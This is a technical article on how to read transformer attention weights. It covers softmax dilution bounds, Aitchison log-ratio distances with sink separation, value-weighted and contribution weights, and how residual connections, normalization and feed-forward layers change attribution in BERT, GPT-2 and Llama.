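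### Comparing shares between contexts

The changing total affects comparisons of the same token in two rows as well as correlations. As the first section's example showed, a token's share can fall because its own logit fell or because the sink's rose. Aitchison illustrates this with a planter of water, soil and seed, where rain or wind overnight could change the shares in exactly the same way.

Adding new parts makes shares even harder to compare. *Compositional data analysis* (Greenacre, 2021) describes a table of how European countries divide their spending among defense, the economy, health and education. Adding culture and social protection to the table lowers every existing share, by a different proportion in each country. The same happens to attention weights when a prompt gets longer.

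Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove how far this dilution must go. Suppose every logit in a row of n tokens lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, and call the difference δ. Then each weight satisfies

(1/n) · exp(−δ) ≤ pᵢ ≤ (1/n) · exp(δ)

The numerator of a weight is at most exp(M), and the denominator has n terms that are each at least exp(m), so the weight is at most exp(M − m)/n. Swapping m and M gives the lower limit. If δ stays the same while n grows, every weight, including that of the most relevant token, must shrink toward zero in proportion to 1/n.

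The proof would be of little use if logits could grow without limit as prompts get longer, so Veličković and colleagues also prove that they can't in a standard transformer. The model starts from a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors lie in a bounded region. Each layer either applies a continuous function, which maps a closed, bounded region to another one, or takes a weighted average, which can't leave the region spanned by the vectors it averages. The queries, keys and their dot products are therefore bounded at every layer, with limits that don't depend on the length of the text.

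These limits can be very loose. When Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B, a small Google model, δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. With the average δ, no token in a row of 4,000 could have a weight above about 7 percent. With the largest δ, the upper limit would not fall below 100 percent until the row had about 2.6 million tokens. Dilution therefore seriously constrains some heads at ordinary lengths, but the sharpest heads can still put most of their weight on one token. Putting 84 percent of a 4,000-token row's weight on a single sink, for example, needs a δ of about 10.

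Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The network was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, 89.7 percent with 128, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. The attention weights became steadily more even as the sets grew. Some errors probably have another cause, since a larger set contains more items that are nearly as large as the largest, and one of these sometimes gets the highest logit. Sharpening the weights without retraining helped only a little, raising accuracy with 1,024 items from 53.8 to 57.7 percent.

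### What the GPT-2 tests measured

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) extends the result beyond softmax. It shows that with bounded logits, the weights still shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, if the exponential is replaced with any smooth positive function that does not depend on n. Changing the numerator this way doesn't fix the problem because the weights are still divided by a total that grows with the text. Some newer designs instead multiply the logits by the logarithm of the length, which keeps the largest weight roughly constant. Others drop the fixed total, but Veličković and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to rank tokens meaningfully.

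Mudarisov and colleagues tested their theory on all 144 attention heads of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using text from *War and Peace*. They took the N tokens with the largest weights, added up their vectors multiplied by their weights, and measured how far this sum was from the weighted vectors of all the other tokens. They didn't report how the raw weights changed with length.

With the number of selected tokens, N, fixed at 5, the total distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text as it increased from 32 to 1,024 tokens. When N reached about 6 percent of the text, or roughly 60 tokens out of 1,024, the distances were no longer statistically distinguishable from what the paper's formula predicts for randomly chosen tokens. A separate test counted a selected token as distinguishable if its weighted vector was closer to the sum than that of any token outside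 the selection. The proportion of selected tokens that met this criterion fell as N rose to about 16, then leveled off between 70 and 85 percent.

They conclude that a head can separate only a small number of tokens from the rest of a long text. This is plausible, but the distance results are weaker support than they look. The distance sums one term for each token outside the selection, so it tends to grow as the text gets longer and shrink as the selection gets bigger, even if the typical distance per token stays the same. Finding no statistical difference from random selection also doesn't show that a head's choices are random. The proof is better evidence on the comparability of attention weights than these experiments are.

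### Correcting for length

An analyst might try to correct for dilution by multiplying each weight by the number of tokens in the row. A token with an even share would then score 1, however long the row is. This works if the added tokens are similar to the ones already there, but it can be very misleading if they aren't.

The first section's row has logits of 4 for the sink, 2 for A and 1 for B. Adding 100 filler tokens with logits of 0 raises the denominator from 64.71 to 164.71, because each filler adds 1. A's weight falls from 0.114 to 0.045, although its logit is unchanged. If the weight is corrected by multiplying it by the number of tokens, A's score rises from 0.34 to 4.62. The raw weight suggests that the head attends to A less than half as much as before, and the corrected score suggests that it attends to A more than thirteen times as much. A's weight is still 2.72 times B's.

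## The case for comparing ratios of attention weights

The ratio of A's weight to B's stays at 2.72 when the sink's logit rises, when an analyst drops the sink, and when 100 filler tokens are added to the row. In 1982 Aitchison proposed analyzing compositions using ratios like this one instead of the shares themselves. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, explain that Aitchison mostly had incomplete lists in mind, such as rock samples with weights for only five of their many components.

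Aitchison also took the logarithm of each ratio. Ratios of 4 and 1/4 describe equal and opposite imbalances, and their logarithms, 1.39 and −1.39, are equally far from zero.

With attention weights, the logarithm also undoes softmax. The log-ratio of two weights is the difference between their logits, and each logit is a dot product of the query q with a key k, so

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d

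where d is the number of entries in a key. The log-ratio depends on the query and two keys. A single weight depends on every key in the row.

### Centered log-ratios and Lee's energy field

A row of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise ratios, which is 499,500 for a thousand tokens. The centered log-ratio reduces these to one number per token by comparing each weight with the geometric mean of the row, g(p), which is the nth root of the product of all the weights:

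clr(p)ᵢ = log(pᵢ / g(p)) = log pᵢ − (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n

Each log pᵢ equals the logit zᵢ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The denominator is the same for the whole row, so subtracting the average removes it, and what remains is zᵢ minus the average logit. An analyst can therefore recover the centered logits from the weights alone. For the worked example's weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the centered log-ratios are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, exactly what we get by subtracting 2.33 from the logits 4, 2 and 1. (The same identity holds for output probabilities, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out.)

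Lee calls the centered logits the "energy field" and plots them for one head of Llama-3.2-1B on 256 tokens of Dickens. The first token's centered logit averages about 6.1, and the current token's averages about 1.5. The gap of 4.6 means that the head typically gives the first token about 100 times as much weight as the current one. Vertical stripes in the plot mark tokens whose centered logits are high or low for nearly every query.

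The average must cover only the positions the head can read. Lee also defines a version that includes later positions in the average. This shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount, so the differences between tokens stay the same.

### The distance between two rows

The Aitchison distance between two attention rows is the ordinary straight-line distance between their centered log-ratios. This is how it works out when the sink's logit rises from 4 to 5:

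| | Sink | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered log-ratio, before | 1.667 | −0.333 | −1.333 |
| Centered log-ratio, after | 2.333 | −0.667 | −1.667 |
| Change | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

The squares of the changes add up to 0.667, so the distance is √0.667, or 0.816.

We can get the same answer from the pairwise log-ratios by squaring the change in each one, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of tokens. The log-ratios of the sink to A and of the sink to B both rise by 1, and the log-ratio of A to B doesn't change, so the result is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

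The three centered scores always sum to zero, so two numbers are enough to describe the row. Isometric log-ratio coordinates do this without changing any distances. For this row, a convenient pair is

x = √(2/3) · (z_sink − (z_A + z_B) / 2)
y = √(1/2) · (z_A − z_B)

The first coordinate compares the sink with the content tokens, and the second compares A with B. The row moves from (2.04, 0.71) to (2.86, 0.71), so the whole distance of 0.816 is along the sink's axis. Other axes would give the same distance, since they only rotate the coordinates. But as Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, the choice of axes largely determines whether anyone can interpret the coordinates.

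### Separating the sink from the content

Papamichalis and Ruane prove that this separation is exact for any number of tokens:

(Aitchison distance)² = (content distance)² + (change in sink balance)²

The content distance is the Aitchison distance after dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights. The sink balance is √((n − 1)/n) times the logarithm of the ratio of the sink's weight to the geometric mean of the content weights. In the example, the content distance is 0 and the sink balance changes by 0.816.

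The formula is Pythagoras's theorem, because the two kinds of change are always at right angles. Raising only the sink's logit lowers all the centered content scores by the same amount, while redistributing weight within the content changes those scores by amounts that sum to zero. Suppose A and B also swap logits, so the row goes from (4, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 2). The squared distance is now 2.667, of which 0.667 comes from the sink and 2 from the content.

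This is the most useful result for someone reading attention weights, because it keeps them from mistaking a change in the sink for a change in how the head weights words relative to each other. Many common measures mix the two changes, so their results can depend on whether the analyst includes the sink.

The sink term, though, depends on how attention is divided among the content tokens as well as on the sink share. For example, one row might have 0.84 on the sink and 0.08 on each of two content tokens, while another has 0.84 on the sink and 0.159 and 0.001 on the content tokens. The sink share is the same in both, but the sink balance differs by 1.51 because the geometric mean of the content weights is much lower in the second row. Papamichalis and Ruane write that the balance retains the absolute sink share, but an analyst can recover the share from the balance only by also knowing how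 the content divides.

The full Aitchison distance also has no upper limit as the sink grows. If the content stays fixed, the distance is √((n − 1)/n) times the change in the logarithm of s/(1 − s). A rise in the sink share from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. A comparison that ignores the sink has to use the content distance instead.

### Biases, temperature and the axioms

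Adding the same constant to B's logit in both rows doesn't change the Aitchison distance between the rows. If we add 3, the logits (4, 2, 1) and (5, 2, 1) become (4, 2, 4) and (5, 2, 4), and the distance is still 0.816. The straight-line distance between the raw weights rises from 0.117 to 0.317, although the two rows still differ only in the sink's logit.

The striped tokens in Lee's plot show why this could help. If a token attracts attention regardless of the query, most of that extra attraction should cancel out when an analyst compares two rows of the same head on the same text. Comparing different heads this way probably helps less, because each head has its own keys and a token may attract one but not another.

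Temperature is a number that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 2 halves all Aitchison distances, so their order stays the same. Papamichalis and Ruane tested an alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They dropped the sink and rescaled the content logits by factors between 0.5 and 2. Under the divergence, this changed the result of up to 6.6 percent of comparisons of which of two heads was closer to a third. Under the content distance, rescaling can't change these results if every head gets the same factor, but it can if different heads get different factors.

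Papamichalis and Ruane argue that these properties nearly force the choice of distance. They prove that the Aitchison distance, up to a constant multiple, is the only one that meets five conditions:

- It is a proper distance: symmetric, zero only for identical rows, and never longer than a detour through a third row.
- Adding the same bias to both rows leaves it unchanged.
- Multiplying all the logits by a factor multiplies it by the size of that factor.
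- It satisfies the parallelogram law, the rule for sides and diagonals that holds in ordinary geometry.
- Relabeling the tokens doesn't affect it.

Papamichalis and Ruane call the conditions on biases and temperature "the transformer's own knobs", but nothing in a transformer corresponds to the parallelogram law. They show that without this law, other distances also qualify, such as the sum of the absolute differences between centered log-ratios. So the proof gives good reasons to compare logits but weaker reasons to square the differences.

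The proof also covers only rows with a fixed number of tokens. If logit differences have a similar spread in short and long rows, distances between rows with 100 times as many tokens will be about 10 times as large, so raw Aitchison distances from short and long prompts aren't directly comparable.

### Telling dilution from lost discrimination

A relevant token's weight can fall in a long prompt because of dilution, but also because the head separates the token less clearly from the others.

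Suppose a row has ten tokens, and one logit is 4 higher than the others, which are all equal. That token's weight is 0.86. If we add 90 more tokens like the others, its weight falls to 0.36. Its weight would also be 0.36 in the ten-token row if the gap shrank from 4 to 1.6. The weight alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the log-ratio of that token's weight to any other token's is 4 in the first and 1.6 in the second.

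Hilton-Jones, Norman and Zhu (2026), in *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry*, use relative distances between tokens to make this distinction. They show that under idealized conditions the relative differences don't disappear just because the input is long. They also work out how strongly the scores must be adjusted under realistic conditions for the model to keep making clear choices. According to Papamichalis and Ruane, Hilton-Jones et al. also derive a linear relation between temperature scaling and the Aitchison distance, which agrees with the scaling rule above.

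The right adjustment depends on how the logits are distributed. A factor that grows with the logarithm of the length would work in the ten-token example, but only because the gap stays at 4 and the other tokens all have the same logit. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many competing logits lie within each distance of the highest one. This explains why earlier analyses recommended different factors, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Gaps between logits are logarithms of ratios between attention weights, so an analyst can get this information from ratios but not from the size of one weight.

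*The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a study of distracting passages in long prompts, estimates that each token from a hard distractor, one that resembles the relevant passage, adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token from an easy one. If 1 percent of 128,000 distractor tokens were hard, they would get about 77 percent of the attention that goes to distractors. The study used logits because some attention weights were too small for the computer to represent at this length. Sharpening attention by lowering the temperature to 0.9 consistently reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so sharper attention isn't always better, at least in a model that wasn't trained with it.

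Dilution is itself harmful. In the 100-token row, the relevant token supplies 36 percent of the head's average instead of 86 percent, even though the log-ratio is unchanged. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* identifies dilution as the reason its retrieval model fails when there are very many documents. One of its remedies is to score whole documents first and include only a shortlist in the softmax, which reduces the number of tokens in the denominator. Ratios help explain why a weight fell, but the weight determines how much of the token's value vector reaches the output.

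### Tiny weights can dominate the distance

The main objection to log-ratios is that a head's output is linear in the weights, not in their logarithms. A ratio between two tiny weights can change enormously with almost no effect on the output. Here are three possible rows over three content tokens:

| | A | B | C | Aitchison distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.6 | 0.399999 | 0.000001 | 0 |
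| C gains 0.1 percent of the attention | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 5.64 |
| B gains 30 percent of the attention | 0.3 | 0.699999 | 0.000001 | 0.89 |

The change to C counts more than six times as much as the change to A and B. But if the value vectors differ from one another by similar amounts, the change to A and B affects the output about 300 times as much as the change to C does.

Papamichalis and Ruane raise this objection themselves, noting that a weight of 10⁻¹⁷ "moves nothing". They reply that their claims are about how to analyze attention rows, not about what the model does with them. They "make no claim that computation 'uses' log-ratios", and they run a separate test, removing heads, to see whether the measures matter to the model. They also point out that rival distance measures have problems too, since two others they tried also led to different conclusions with and without the sink.

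In their third reply, they measured how much tiny weights affect the content distance in practice. Pairs of tokens in which the smaller weight was below one millionth contributed 4.6 percent of the squared content distance in GPT-2 and at most about 0.7 percent in the other nine models. These contributions were small partly because the tiny weights tended to be similar across heads, so the differences between them nearly canceled.

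The audit is reassuring about extreme cases, but it is a fairly easy test. It used one averaged row for each head, and averaging smooths out unusual values. It also covered only the first 64 tokens of each text. In Llama-3.2-1B's averaged rows, the sink share is 0.94, so the other 63 tokens have an average weight of about 0.001, a thousand times the audit's threshold. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens with a sink share of 0.84, the average content weight would be 0.0000016, so weights near the threshold would be typical. The audit also would not count weights of a hundred-thousandth as tiny, although they too do very little.

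It is also unclear how much logarithms add once the analyst has dropped the sink. Papamichalis and Ruane compared the content distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence on rows without the sink. The two measures ranked pairs of heads by similarity in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of about 0.96 or higher, but they disagreed about the most similar head for 13 to 27 percent of heads. Papamichalis and Ruane conclude that removing the sink is the "dominant stabilizer". Someone who doubts that log-ratios matter to the model could therefore drop the sink, keep the ordinary shares and still get much of the benefit.

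Log-ratios have a computational meaning in at least one idealized case. *Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families* proves that a single head can carry out Bayes' rule exactly for certain kinds of data. The weights are then the probabilities of hypotheses, and the log-ratio of two weights is the log odds between them. A log-ratio of 1 between A and B would mean that the evidence favors A by 2.72 to 1. But even this head outputs an average weighted by the probabilities, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million hardly affects the result. The proof also doesn't show that trained heads carry out Bayes' rule.

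### Centered scores still depend on the other tokens

Centered log-ratios, unlike pairwise ones, change when the sink's logit changes, and adding tokens can change them much more. Adding the 100 filler tokens with logits of 0 raises A's centered score from −0.33 to 1.93, so a heat map of centered scores could also mislead a reader.

An analyst can drop the sink before centering to avoid its influence. A's score is then 0.5 and B's is −0.5, both before and after the sink's logit rises. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) recommends the same approach for compositions in general, rescaling the parts of interest and then recomputing their log-ratios. Dropping the sink doesn't help with the filler tokens, which are content too. To compare prompts of different lengths, it is safer to choose tokens that occur in both and compare their ratios directly.

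### Zeros and masked tokens

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so log-ratios need a rule for zeros. Softmax never produces an exact zero from finite logits, but rounding can, and the mask that hides later positions does. The usual fix for rounding is to replace each zero with a small number such as 10⁻⁶. The choice of number can matter, because using 10⁻⁷ instead changes the token's log-ratio with every other token by 2.3. An analyst who has the logits can avoid this problem by working from them.

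Masked tokens are a different case, since the head couldn't read them. Papamichalis and Ruane compare rows only on tokens that both could read. In their language-model experiments, they compared attention to the first 64 tokens, using only queries from later positions. This avoided zeros from masking but left out 29 to 52 percent of the attention. Comparing only shared tokens also hides real differences between heads, such as when one can read the whole text and another only the last few hundred tokens.

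Some designs produce exact zeros on purpose. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a replacement for softmax that gives zero weight to every token whose score is below a threshold. If a fixed number of tokens score far enough above the rest, they can keep their weights however long the text is. This prevents dilution in those cases, but a token's log-ratio is undefined whenever its weight is zero. Replacing the zeros with small positive numbers would hide the difference between a token with no weight and one with very little.

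### Is an attention row a complete composition?

Some statisticians who work on compositions think log-ratios are optional. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues argued in their reappraisal of Aitchison's work that a method can be useful without being exactly coherent, and that good practice doesn't require isometric log-ratios. Greenacre and Erb go further for what they call complete compositions, which include every possible part.

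Greenacre and Erb's main example is how people spend a 24-hour day. Nobody can add an activity without taking time from the others, so a negative correlation between work and leisure describes a real trade-off rather than an artifact. They argue that analysts can use the original hours in this case, and that coherence "is no longer relevant" because there is no larger composition to be coherent with. Using the hours also avoids the problem of zeros, which made up 47.6 percent of the values in their data on 980 people and 14 groups of activities.

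The two scales can give very different impressions. On a log scale, going from 10 to 20 minutes of exercise counts as much as going from four to eight hours of work, because both double. Whether that is sensible depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Yamada and colleagues, by contrast, write that Aitchison's geometry is "not a modeling choice", because it is the only one that respects the invariances of compositional data. The two views are less opposed than they sound, because the geometry follows if ratios alone carry information, and Greenacre and Erb deny that premise for complete compositions.

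Greenacre and Erb don't discuss attention, but a single attention row seems to fit their definition. It includes every token the head can read at that position, and the total of 1 is a real limit because the head outputs a weighted average. When the sink's share rises from 0.844 to 0.936, A does supply less of that average. The ordinary shares are therefore a reasonable way to describe how one head divides its attention in one row.

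The argument applies less neatly when an analyst compares prompts of different lengths or asks only about content tokens. For a similar case in the time-use data, Greenacre and Erb suggest that a researcher interested only in leisure can treat the leisure activities as a complete composition and keep total leisure time as a separate variable. For attention, this would mean reporting the sink share alongside the division of the remaining weight. That would separate the sink from the content much as Papamichalis and Ruane do, but without logarithms. It would not correct for prompt length, because dilution affects the content shares but not the ratio between two particular tokens.

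## The case for weighting attention by what each token contributes

Shares and log-ratios describe how a head divides its attention, but they leave out the value vectors that the weights multiply. Some researchers therefore score each token by the vector it adds to the head's output. They disagree about how to turn that vector into a score, particularly about whether its length is enough.

### Vector lengths in BERT

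The best-known version comes from Kobayashi and colleagues. Let pⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and let fⱼ be the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. Value-weighted attention, pⱼ · ‖fⱼ‖, is the length of the vector that the token adds to the head's output, o.

If all the vectors had the same length, this measure would rank tokens exactly as the weights do. In an average BERT head, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22 percent of their mean, but the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. The Spearman rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the marker that opens each text, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. So the correction matters most for markers and punctuation, where it removes most of the apparent focus.

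Vector length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common first, and found that this rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are short, which a heat map of attention weights would not show. Without markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, a smaller but still clear difference.

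They also tried the measure on a task with known answers. They trained small models to translate German into English, matched each English word to the German word with the highest score, and compared these matches with human annotations. The table gives error rates averaged over five training runs.

| Which English word to match | Layers | Weights | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to write | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
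| | Average layer | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The word the model has just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| | Average layer | 68.5 | 60.4 |

Value-weighted attention did better in every row, and its best result beat fast_align, a conventional alignment tool with an error rate of 28.4. Another tool, GIZA++, reached 21.0. However, matching the word just read instead of the next one helped the best layer much more than switching measures did. Some of the gain from value-weighting probably comes from the end-of-sentence token, which has large weights but short vectors. An analyst might get part of that gain just by skipping the token, as Clark and colleagues skipped BERT's markers.

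Researchers still use vector lengths. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used the length of each head's output to find heads that are more active when a text is more like a story. They switched off the selected heads and checked whether prediction got worse mainly on story-like texts. The correlation was only 0.27 for 28 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.65 for a set of selected neurons. It's unclear whether length was a poor criterion for choosing heads or whether heads matter less than neurons for predicting story-like text.

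### Adding direction

Length alone can't account for vectors that cancel, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how far each token's weighted vector extends in the direction of the output:

cⱼ = (o · pⱼfⱼ) / ‖o‖²

This is the contribution weight. The contribution weights of a head at one position sum to one, because the weighted vectors add up to o, and o · o equals ‖o‖². The formula also splits into three factors:

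cⱼ = pⱼ × (‖fⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, fⱼ)

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the output, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A token with a negative contribution weight makes the output shorter along the output's direction.

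Cunningham and Muça Cirone used regressions to find which factors matter most in Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 5 million contribution weights from ordinary web text, measured here against the whole layer's output. The table shows how much of the variance in these weights each product of factors explained.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 8% | 45% |
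| Attention weight × relative length | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight × cosine | 61% | 83% |
| Relative length × cosine | 73% | 2% |

For later tokens, attention weights explain slightly under half the variance. Adding direction raises this to 83 percent, while adding length raises it only to 58 percent. Results on math problems were similar. For the first token, the weight explains almost none of it, and direction matters much more, partly because the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens.

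All three factors together would explain 100 percent in these regressions, because their product is the contribution weight by definition. The regressions therefore show that attention weights are a poor substitute for contribution weights, but not that contribution weights are the right thing to measure. Evidence for that has to come from experiments such as removing tokens.

However, the regressions are evidence against using length alone. Across pairs of tokens, the cosine with the output was centered near zero, so a long vector is about as likely to oppose the output as to support it. The three factors were also only weakly correlated with one another, so an analyst can't infer the direction from the weight or the length.

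### Three rankings of the same tokens

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. An attention head assigns three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and each token's vector has two entries.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (−0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| **Attention weight** | **0.80** | **0.15** | **0.05** |
| Weighted vector | (−0.08, 0.08) | (0.15, 0) | (0, 0.10) |
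| **Value-weighted attention** | **0.113** | **0.150** | **0.100** |
| Cosine with the output | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| **Contribution weight** | **0.24** | **0.28** | **0.48** |

The weighted vectors add up to (0.07, 0.18), which has a squared length of 0.0373. Token 3's contribution weight, for example, is 0.10 × 0.18 / 0.0373, or 0.48. Attention weights rank the tokens 1, 2, 3. Value-weighted attention ranks them 2, 1, 3, and contribution weights rank them 3, 2, 1.

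All three rankings are valid. If we replace a token's vector with zeros and keep the weights unchanged, the output moves by exactly that token's value-weighted attention. Removing token 2 therefore moves the output furthest, turning it by about 45 degrees but hardly changing its length. Removing token 3 moves it less and turns it by only 20 degrees, but shortens it by 45 percent. Contribution weights rank token 3 first because they count only the part of each vector that lies along the output.

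This part may not be what matters to the rest of the model, because later layers read the running state through their own matrices, which may pick out some other direction. If a later head read only the first entry of each vector, token 2 would supply 0.15, token 1 would supply −0.08, and token 3 would supply nothing.

An earlier attempt to include direction gives yet another result. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) objected to using vector lengths because they ignore direction and because calculating them involves squaring every entry, which can let a few unusually large entries dominate. Their measure starts from the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of a token's vector and those of the output. The smaller this distance, the larger the token's contribution, which is zero if the distance exceeds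 the sum of the absolute values of the output's entries. They then rescale the contributions to sum to one.

This rule assigns the entire contribution to token 3 in the example above. The output's absolute entries sum to 0.25, and the distances are 0.25, 0.26 and 0.15, so tokens 1 and 2 get zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that a distance can't distinguish a vector that reinforces the output from one that partly cancels it. The cutoff can also be harsh, since token 2 gets zero even though it has the longest weighted vector.

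### Contribution weights are shares too

Because contribution weights sum to one, one token's weight can change when another token's vector changes. This is a version of the problem that contribution weights were partly meant to solve. They can also change much more than attention weights can, because they may be negative and have no upper limit.

Suppose two tokens write along a single line, and token A's weighted vector is always 1.

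| Token B's vector | Output | A's contribution weight | B's contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | −9 |
| −0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | −19 |
| −1.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 11 |

A writes the same vector in every row, but its contribution weight goes from 2 to 20 and then to −10. These weights are correct as fractions of the output, but they are not very useful for comparing rows when the contributions nearly cancel. The risk is probably highest in heads that are close to idle and where the first token's contribution opposes the others. An average over many positions could also depend heavily on a few of these cases.

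Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define contribution weights for a whole layer, by comparing each token's vector with the summed output of all the heads. This should be more stable, since one head's output can cancel without the layer's output doing so. But a token's score in one head then depends on every other head's output. If A's vector of 1 is half of the layer's output, and another head's vector in the same direction grows from 1 to 3, A's contribution weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

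The single-head version can also hide a real change. In the earlier sink example, the weights of A and B both fall by 59 percent. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output also shrinks by 59 percent. But the contribution weights of A and B don't change, just as their shares wouldn't change if an analyst dropped the sink and rescaled. Value-weighted attention falls by 59 percent because it isn't divided by a total. An analyst who uses contribution weights should therefore also report the length of the head's output vector.

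### Residual connections and normalization

The scores so far all measure what a token adds to the output of attention. The layer then adds this output to the running state, which may be much larger, so a token that supplies half of a head's output could still contribute only a tiny part of the result.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) accounted for both this addition, known as the residual connection, and the normalization that follows it in BERT. Normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number. The result splits exactly into one vector per token if every token's part is divided by the standard deviation of the full sum.

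They then measured how much of each position's new vector came from other positions. They took the length of the part from other positions and divided it by that length plus the length of the part from the position itself. These are the averages for the standard version of BERT:

| What the calculation includes | Part from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Value-weighted attention | 85.2% |
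| Attention weights, assuming the residual connection counts for half | 48.6% |
| Value-weighted attention and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with normalization | 18.8% |

Including the residual connection in the analysis makes a much bigger difference than switching from weights to vector lengths. A heat map of one BERT layer mostly shows information moving between words, but each position's output from the whole attention step still comes mainly from that position's own input. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers could replace many heads' attention patterns with uniform ones and lose little accuracy.

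A small contribution from other positions can still be important. BERT has to guess masked words from context, since nothing else could identify them. Yet in the middle and later layers, 19 to 30 percent of the vector at a masked word came from other positions, which is more than the 15 to 20 percent for tokens overall but still a minority. The percentages are therefore a good guide to how much of a vector changes, but not to how useful the change is.

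The formulas also depend on where a model applies normalization. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives them for Llama and Qwen, which use a normalization that doesn't subtract the average. The open models OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalize the output of attention before adding it to the running state. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an analysis that left out this step and overestimated the attention heads' contributions by a factor of about three. An automatic check missed the error because it only rejected totals that were too low. The paper fixes the problem by applying the normalization to each head's part and rejecting totals that are more than 10 percent off in either direction.

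### Feed-forward networks

After attention, each layer applies a feed-forward network to every position separately. This network doesn't move information between positions, but it can amplify one token's part of a vector and suppress another's. It is harder to include because it is nonlinear, so applying it to each token's part separately and adding the results doesn't give its output for the whole vector.

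Two papers work around this in ways that look different. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients, which average a function's slope along a path from zero to the actual input. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the nonlinear function with a straight line through zero and the actual point.

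At this step, the two methods give the same answer. Suppose the tokens supply x₁, …, xₙ to one neuron, S is their sum, and the neuron outputs g(S), with g(0) = 0. The average slope of g between 0 and S is g(S)/S, which is also the slope of the straight line. Both methods therefore credit token j with

xⱼ · g(S) / S

and these credits add up to g(S).

The credits add up exactly, but they can be misleading about how much each token affects the output. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −3 to a neuron that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The input is −1, so the neuron outputs zero and both tokens get zero credit. But without the second token, the neuron would have output 2.

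In the 2023 experiments, feed-forward networks changed the maps of which token contributed to which, but not drastically. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after each step. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalization changed the maps more, by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. The residual connection and normalization around the feed-forward network tended to undo part of the network's effect.

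### From positions back to words

Contribution weights have the same labeling problem as heat maps because positions in later layers hold mixtures of words. Using gradients, Brunner and colleagues estimated that a position's own input token contributed a median of 30.6 percent of that position's vector after BERT's first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30 percent of positions.

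These figures seem to clash with the 2021 finding that a position keeps about 81 percent of its vector in each attention step. The methods differ, so we can't compare them exactly, but keeping 81 percent twelve times in a row leaves about 8 percent. Brunner and colleagues also found that a linear map could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93 percent of the time, so a small part of the vector can be enough to preserve the token's identity.

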